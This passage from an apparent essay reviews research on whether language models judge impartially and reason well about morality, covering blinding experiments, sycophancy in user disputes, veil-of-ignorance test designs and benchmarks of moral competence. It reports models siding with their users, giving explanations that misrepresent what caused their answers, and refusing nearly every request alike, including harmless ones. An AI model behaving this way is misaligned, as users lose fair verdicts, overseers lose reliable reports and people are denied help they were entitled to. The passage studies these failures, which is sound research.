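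A person can't forget an applicant's race and decide again, but a developer can run a second copy of a model on a prompt that omits it. Christian and Mazor gave each model a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of itself that received only that prompt.

GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24 per cent of trials when told to ignore race and gender, and in 35 per cent when told to imagine not knowing them. For Qwen, the figures were 30 and 8 per cent. Neither model used it much when told not to discriminate. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in its messages to the copy, but 33 per cent of them included "he" or "she" under the first instruction, and 18 per cent did under the second. For Qwen, 78 and 65 per cent of messages included one of these pronouns. Some messages left out the question, so the copy was not told what to decide.

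Christian and Mazor then supplied the copy's answer themselves, using a properly redacted prompt. Suppose the copy says "yes" with probability b. If the model says "yes" with probability p after hearing "yes" from the copy, and with probability q after hearing "no", its overall probability of "yes" is

b × p + (1 − b) × q

With b at 30 per cent, p at 95 and q at 5, this comes to 32 per cent, close to the copy's 30. Both models mostly deferred to the copy. Their answers were closer to the truly blind ones than under any other method, and no significant race or gender differences remained.

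The copy can't respond to a race or gender it has no information about, so the experiment tested whether the model would accept the copy's answer. The model may have accepted that answer without recognising it as fairer. Wang and Koch found that GPT-4o usually adopted an answer that the prompt presented as the model's own, even when the researchers had planted it. If we only want the blind verdict, it would be simpler to use the copy's answer directly.

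### Disputes in which the user takes part

Christian and Mazor also wrote 60 disputes, on subjects such as washing-up, inheritance and loans. Every prompt contained both parties' accounts, labelled "my side" and "their side", and the model had to answer "You" or "Them". They swapped the labels and the order of the accounts to make four versions of each dispute, or 240 prompts in total. The model had the same information whichever party was the user, unlike in tests where only one party tells the story.

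Changing which party was the user shifted GPT-4.1's lean by 9.34 logits on average, and Qwen's by 16.10. In an otherwise evenly balanced dispute, a shift of 9.34 logits would lead the model to side with the user about 99 per cent of the time, whichever party that was. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority.

None of the instructions made Qwen much less partial, and its average shift stayed above 11 logits. GPT-4.1's average shift fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits when the user told it to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know. When the user told it not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 overcorrected and favoured the other party by 5.94 logits. A user who asks a model not to be sycophantic may therefore get an answer that is biased against them.

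To blind the copy, Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". The models rarely made good use of the tool in these disputes, so the researchers again supplied the copy's answer. GPT-4.1 overrode that answer in 21 per cent of cases overall, 24 per cent when it went against the user and 17 per cent when it favoured the user. Christian and Mazor report that Qwen overrode it in 15 per cent of cases overall, but their figures for the two kinds of case are 11 and 6 per cent, which can't average to 15. Both models still favoured the user after seeing the blind answer, though much less than with instructions alone.

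Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", but sycophancy can't explain why GPT-4.1 overrode 17 per cent of the answers that favoured the user. The difference of seven percentage points suggests partiality, though the word "my" might have influenced the second decision as automatically as the first. The method still has a practical advantage, because anyone who reads the record can see both the blind answer and the model's departure from it.

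Both models gave single-word answers, so they could not reason before deciding, and newer models have since replaced them. A current model that reasoned through the dispute first might be better at imagining the blind answer, but it might instead be better at finding reasons to override it.

### Neuman's proposed conditions

In these experiments, the blinded copy lacked a fact about the people it was judging. Rawls and Harsanyi instead asked the judge to imagine not knowing her own position in society. Neuman's *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that a language model may be well suited to this because it has no class, race or life story to set aside. It could approach impartiality by drawing on many people's points of view, which Neuman calls a "view from everywhere".

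The disputes show that a model with no place in society can still favour its user. Neuman also warns that a model may sound impartial for several reasons. It may be applying a principle, averaging the opinions in its training text or repeating the views of educated, English-speaking institutions, or its developers may have rewarded talk of fairness.

To tell these apart, Neuman proposes comparing a model's choices under different conditions:

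- Default: the prompt gives the model no identity.
- Assigned identity: the prompt tells it that it is, say, rich or poor, an employer or a worker.
- Veil: it doesn't know which position it will occupy.
- Stated chances: it has an equal chance of becoming each person, or chances weighted by population.
- Invented groups: the prompt describes the population, income, health and opportunities of peoples called the Orins, Belans and Taves.

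The two versions of "stated chances" are the same unless "equal" means an equal chance of belonging to each *group*. Suppose there are 900 Orins and 100 Taves. A harsh policy gives each Orin 60 units of well-being and each Tave 10, and a mild policy gives each Orin 50 and each Tave 40. If the model had an equal chance of becoming each person, it would have a 90 per cent chance of being an Orin, and the harsh policy would have the higher average, by 55 to 49. If it had an equal chance of belonging to each group, the mild policy would have the higher average, by 45 to 35.

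The wording therefore affects what the test can show. If the prompt gives a model an equal chance of becoming each person, the model will choose the harsh policy if it judges by the average and the mild policy if it protects the worst off. If the prompt instead gives it an equal chance of belonging to each group, it will choose the mild policy under either rule, so a researcher couldn't tell which rule it had used.

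The invented names are meant to stop the model from repeating familiar political opinions. If its choice changes only when a real ethnic group replaces the Taves in the same circumstances, it is responding to the name. Neuman also suggests reversing familiar roles, so that a formerly dominant group is now the worst off. A model that applies Rawls's principle should protect whoever is worst off now. Comparing models before and after their later training could show when such a tendency appears.

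Neuman's abstract describes data comparing human judgements with those of models at different stages of training, but the draft contains no results. It is currently a plan for an experiment and provides no evidence that models judge well behind a veil of ignorance.

### What blinding cannot do

Suppose a woman applies for a job and explains a five-year gap in her employment by saying that she was looking after her children. The explanation is relevant to her application, but it may also reveal her sex, which is not. If we remove everything that hints at her sex, we may remove the explanation too, and she will look like someone who simply didn't work. If we leave the explanation in, a model may infer that she is a woman and mark her down for it.

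Facts that act as clues in this way are called proxies. In the experiments, the most obvious proxy was a pronoun the models had failed to remove. Real applications also contain first names, schools, addresses and sports clubs, and removing all of them might leave too little to judge.

Whether a fact is relevant also depends on the decision. Christian and Mazor left age out of their experiment because they couldn't separate legitimate from illegitimate uses of it. The existing cases they drew on included 100-year-olds who wanted to join the army, and a recruiter has good reason to consider age. They acknowledge that knowing a fact can sometimes make a decision fairer. Neuman makes a similar point about race, arguing that a judge who has to forget a person's race may also forget what racism has done to them.

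Blinding also can't supply missing information. If Tom describes the loan without Ruth there to correct him, a model that doesn't know he is the user can't favour him for being the user, but it may still clear him because of what he left out.

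## What passing the tests shows about a model's moral reasoning

Suppose a language model blames Tom for his false promise whoever tells the story, and gives the same verdict when a researcher changes the names and the day of the week. This consistency does not show that the model reasons well about morality, because stable verdicts can be wrong. Even if the verdicts are correct, the model might have reached them by imitating what people have written about similar cases, and the reasons it gives may have had no influence on them.

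### A consistent rule can be a bad one

Suppose we apply the rule "Anyone who borrows money from a friend acts wrongly" to 100 loan stories. In 40 the borrower lies, as Tom did, and in 60 the borrower is honest. Under this rule the borrower is always in the wrong, whatever the names are and whoever tells the story, so the flip rate is zero and the verdicts never favour the teller. But the verdict is right for only 40 of the 100 borrowers.

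A model that judged 94 of the 100 stories correctly in both versions and contradicted itself on the other six would have a flip rate of 6 per cent. A ranking by flip rate alone would put the rule above this model.

Some real models behave rather like the rule. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, describes a study in which he and his colleagues asked models for help getting round rules, some of which were unjust or absurd. The study also included requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. xAI's Grok helped with the harmless requests but also with many of the obviously harmful ones. Both could have produced these results without favouring any particular user, because their fault was failing to distinguish good requests from bad ones.

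A swap test can catch this fault if it also includes changes that *should* alter the verdict. For example, if we rewrite Tom's story so that he expects to repay the money and does, the rule still implies that he acted wrongly.

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) applied a stricter test of consistency, taken from economics, to 39 models. Each model chose a combination of answers to five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. It chose 161 times, each time from a different set of 100 combinations. Roughly speaking, a model that picks one combination over another shouldn't show the opposite preference elsewhere. Seven models were more consistent than 95 per cent of randomly generated sets of choices. Luck alone would produce about two such models out of 39, so this is some evidence of stable preferences. But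 a model that consistently preferred cruelty would also pass, and Seror warns that consistency isn't moral understanding.

### Performance and competence

Kant published his example of the false promise in 1785, and a model's training data probably includes many discussions of it. The model could condemn Tom because his story resembles a case with a well-known verdict.

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance from moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site at co-author Joshua May's university, performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May, a philosopher, doesn't think current models are morally competent, but he thinks future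 ones might be.

Haas and colleagues propose several ways to test for competence:

- Use new cases that the models can't have read about, and design them so that guessing what the questioner wants to hear doesn't work. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a strange tangle of family relationships.
- Put the same case in different wordings and formats. Models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply.
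- Vary the details, including some that matter and some that don't. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not usually when planning a surprise party. Whether the lie takes place on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference.
- Develop separate evaluations for different cultures, since moral norms vary.

To apply the third proposal to the loan, a researcher could vary whether Tom expects to repay, whether Ruth believes him and whether he needs the money for medicine. She could also vary the weekday, the town and the names. Two versions of each of these six details make 64 stories. In some of them, Ruth knows that Tom can't repay and gives him the money as a gift. A model that relied on the resemblance to Kant's example might condemn Tom anyway.

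Famous cases are much less useful, because models could have learned the answers from the large literature about them. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) gave the models two versions of the trolley problem. Seven would pull a lever to divert the trolley from five people towards one, but only one of those seven, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would push a man off a footbridge to save the five. The eighth declined to choose in either case. Most of the models therefore responded to a difference that many people consider important, though Neuman and colleagues acknowledge that such dilemmas may prompt well-rehearsed summaries.

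Results on newer cases are mixed. In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), human judges compared analyses of 12 cases without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They rated the models' analyses at least as highly as the human ones, but the models did worse when the researchers added irrelevant detail. Lazar, who worked on that study, reports that in a later one with 1,000 cases, distracting material made little difference to which morally relevant features the models identified. He also points out that whoever reduces a real situation to 500 words has already picked out most of what matters.

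Even the best of these tests examine only outputs. A model can't have copied the verdict on a case that nobody has written about, but it might have learned to copy how people generally respond to lies, gifts and threats. If it did this reliably across thousands of unfamiliar cases, it would be hard to say what it lacked. Critics would have to look beyond its verdicts, most obviously to its reasons.

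### Impressive reasons

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought people learn to universalise only as adults, divided moral reasoning into six stages. At stages 1 and 2, people think about punishment and their own advantage. At stages 3 and 4, they think about what others expect of them and what the law requires. At stages 5 and 6, they appeal to rights, social contracts and universal principles. Someone at stage 1 might say that Tom was foolish because Ruth would find out, whereas someone at stage 6 might say that nobody could will Tom's maxim as a universal law.

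In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 replies from 13 models to six dilemmas, and had other language models assign each reply to a stage of moral development. These raters placed 86 per cent of the replies at stages 5 and 6, compared with roughly 20 per cent for people. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models to sound like mature moral reasoners without the development that such language normally reflects.

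The scores alone can't establish how a model reasons. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that developers train models towards the kind of language that is rated at a high stage, and that the scoring models may reward it too. They also treat the similar scores across dilemmas as a sign that the models weren't reasoning about each case. But a person who appealed to rights in both a case about theft and a case about lying would also get similar scores, even if she had thought hard about each.

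Their more direct evidence comes from comparing models' reasons with their choices. The two broadly agreed for most models, but some, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, wrote in the language of stages 5 and 6 while making choices that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of stages 3 and 4. This mismatch is hard to interpret because people can make the same choice for reasons at very different stages. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that would save his dying wife. He might steal it because his family would blame him if he didn't, or because a life matters more than property. A model would fail more clearly if it wrote "Nobody may make a promise he expects to break" and then cleared Tom.

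The Defining Issues Test scores a respondent's choices rather than their prose. It presents a dilemma with 12 statements about it and asks for the four most important in order, which earn 40, 30, 20 and 10 points. The main score is the total points given to statements from stages 5 and 6, so someone whose first and third choices came from those stages would score 60. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) gave this test to several models in English. Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) then repeated it in other languages in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*. ChatGPT scored 48.1 in English, 42.3 in Russian and 25.6 in Hindi. The Hindi score is no better than choosing statements at random. GPT-4 varied less and scored above 40 in every language.

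ChatGPT's lower score in Hindi shows that a high score in English is poor evidence of how a model will reason in another language. It probably doesn't mean that ChatGPT had different principles in Hindi. A person who took the test in a language she half understood would also do badly, and the researchers relied on automatic translation to read the replies.

A model's score may also depend on the form of the test. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored only 35 on the Defining Issues Test in English and 29 in Chinese, which it interprets as between self-preservation and social convention. In Kasat and colleagues' study, the same model's replies averaged stage 5.33. The model seems to have looked far more principled when writing its own answers than when ranking other people's statements, though the two studies used different sets of dilemmas. By contrast, changing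 the prompt within Kasat and colleagues' study had no statistically significant effect. The average was 5.20 when they asked directly and 5.61 when they asked for a moral philosopher's answer.

Even when a model's reasons match its verdict, they may not have produced it. Kasat and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that a model's step-by-step explanation can misrepresent what caused its answer. Chen and colleagues found the same problem in DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. Psychologists have often found that people do this too, reaching a moral verdict by intuition and looking for reasons afterwards.

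A researcher can check a model's stated reason by changing the fact it mentions. If a model blames Tom and cites the fact that he never expected to repay, the researcher can rewrite the story so that he did expect to. If the model still blames him but now cites his failure to thank Ruth, it probably didn't rely on its first reason. The check isn't conclusive, because Tom might have done two things wrong, either of which would justify the blame. It works best on cases with only one fault.

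### Whether the benchmarks are too harsh

Tests of moral reasoning can also make models look worse than they are. In *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), philosophers wrote detailed scoring criteria for 1,000 moral cases. A model writes an analysis of a case, and a second model decides whether the analysis meets each criterion. Strong models typically scored between 60 and 75 per cent.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this comparison is unfair because the philosophers listed everything a good analysis might consider, while the models wrote a single analysis. They therefore asked models to write scoring criteria for 100 of the cases, and measured how many of the philosophers' points the models' criteria covered. The table compares this coverage with the models' scores for their written analyses, both in per cent.

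| Model | Philosophers' points covered by the model's criteria | Score for written analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The models could evidently identify many considerations that they left out of their analyses. But the small, old Mistral 7B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is suspicious. Criteria such as "considers everyone affected" fit almost any case, and a long list of them would cover many of the philosophers' points. Scoring a model's criteria for one case against the philosophers' criteria for a different case would show how much of the match comes from such generic criteria.

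Across 11 models, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 criteria that only the models included and 2,542 that only the philosophers included. Much of the difference comes from advice on how to conduct an analysis, such as presenting a dilemma in a balanced way or admitting uncertainty. If we count only criteria about what matters in a case (consequences, duties and roles), the two sides were roughly level, with 1,448 added by the models and 1,330 by the philosophers.

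They also found that the models' scores depended partly on how the philosophers had worded the criteria. The benchmark's instructions required criteria that most good answers would meet, but GPT-5.4 judged 44 per cent of them too specific. Some combined several demands, for instance that a proposal be both suitable and humane. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

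More general criteria are easier to meet, so some rise in scores was inevitable. The rise supports Zhu and Lazar's claim only if the original demands were unreasonable, and some may have been worth making. Explaining how a consideration affects the conclusion is harder than mentioning it. The small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 on the rewritten version, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro and well above Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that the benchmark now barely separates good reasoners from mediocre ones. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method can't test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations before it. They also point out that nobody knows how people would score on the original task.

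The paper answers several other pessimistic studies, which it summarises. Shaw and colleagues found that irrelevant emotional material could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent. Cheung and colleagues found that models exaggerate some human biases. Rezaei and colleagues found that models understood social norms in video far less well than people do. Grizzard and colleagues found that ChatGPT's judgements agreed with people's less than the high correlation between them suggested. (If a model rated every act two points more harshly than people did, the correlation would be perfect although the two never agreed.)

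Zhu and Lazar's results don't refute these findings, because a model can list the right considerations and still give a verdict that irrelevant material has influenced. Tom's neighbour could write an excellent list of what matters in the loan case and still decide it based on her dislike of him.

### Testing verdicts without a will

Kant's test applies to someone who acts on a maxim, and Hare's to someone who prescribes actions and has preferences that can conflict with those prescriptions. It is far from clear that a language model fits either description.

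For many purposes this may not matter. A court of appeal can examine a judge's rulings without knowing what motivated her. If she jailed one debtor and released another whose case was the same in every universal feature, at least one ruling was wrong, whatever she was thinking. We can examine a committee's decisions or a school's rule book in the same way, even though a rule book has no will. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to psychological tests. It uses "trait" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, and makes no claim about experience or inner states.

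Some of Kant's test carries over too. If a model advises Tom to promise repayment because Ruth will forgive him, Tom can ask whether he could will that maxim as a universal law. The test applies to Tom's will, since the model only suggested the maxim. A model that acts for someone might also have something like a maxim of its own. We worked out Tom's by asking what he would have done in other circumstances, such as a dry morning in Ruth's kitchen. If a software agent borrowing money for its user makes false promises whenever lenders will believe them, and only then, "Make false promises when they work" describes its behaviour as well as it describes Tom's.

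The rest of Kant's test is harder to apply to a model. The prosperous man can't will a world without help because he has ends of his own and may need help to achieve them. If a model has no ends, it can produce the sentence "I will a world in which nobody helps anybody" without contradicting anything it wants.

Hare's test shows even less about a model, because it depends on the reasoner having something to lose. In his example, the creditor B gives up his judgement that he ought to imprison his debtor because he doesn't want to go to prison himself. A model that writes "Then put me in prison too" risks nothing, whereas even Hare's fanatic had a life to lose. When Neuman and colleagues asked who should leave an overcrowded lifeboat, Claude and Gemini offered to sacrifice themselves and Grok assumed that it would stay, but none of them was in any danger.

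Hare's other check on sincerity is whether the speaker acts on the judgement, and researchers can still apply it to models that act. If an agent writes that nobody should overfish and then takes more than its share, its conduct conflicts with what it wrote. Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. He says his own group has mostly studied analytical competence.

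A judge also has a reason to stand by her earlier rulings, since other people rely on them and can hold her to them. A model in a fresh conversation usually has no record of what it told Tom yesterday, so it can't treat that verdict as a commitment. Lazar thinks coherence could partly make up for this, because judgements about different cases that fit together give us grounds to predict the next one. To measure coherence, he and his colleagues wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each giving a stronger reason to choose it than the one before. If a ladder ran from saving one life to saving a thousand, a coherent model should choose the statement over a fixed alternative more often at each step. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent, while a model trained only to predict text scored 10 per cent.

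A model's outputs are therefore enough to show whether it has treated Tom and Ruth alike, but they are much weaker evidence that it holds a principle in Hare's sense, which includes being willing to suffer as a result of it.

### What a failure shows

A failed test is often easier to interpret than a pass. If a model blames Ruth when Tom tells the story but blames Tom when Ruth tells it, and both versions contain the same facts, at least one verdict is wrong. We can conclude this without knowing whether the model was imitating someone or has a will.

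Passing a test shows only how a model handled the cases the researcher tried. A model that contradicts itself in 3 per cent of disputes would still have about a one in 20 chance of showing no contradictions in 100 independent disputes. Over a million similar disputes, it would contradict itself about 30,000 times.

Even a failure rate well above the noise floor may have causes unrelated to morality, such as poor Hindi or a list of answers that omits "nobody was at fault".

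A failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, either. Llama 3.1 8B listed many considerations in its scoring criteria that it left out of its analyses, just as a person may know that a friend is in the wrong and take his side anyway. But a failure does show that people can't rely on the model's verdicts in the conditions where it failed.
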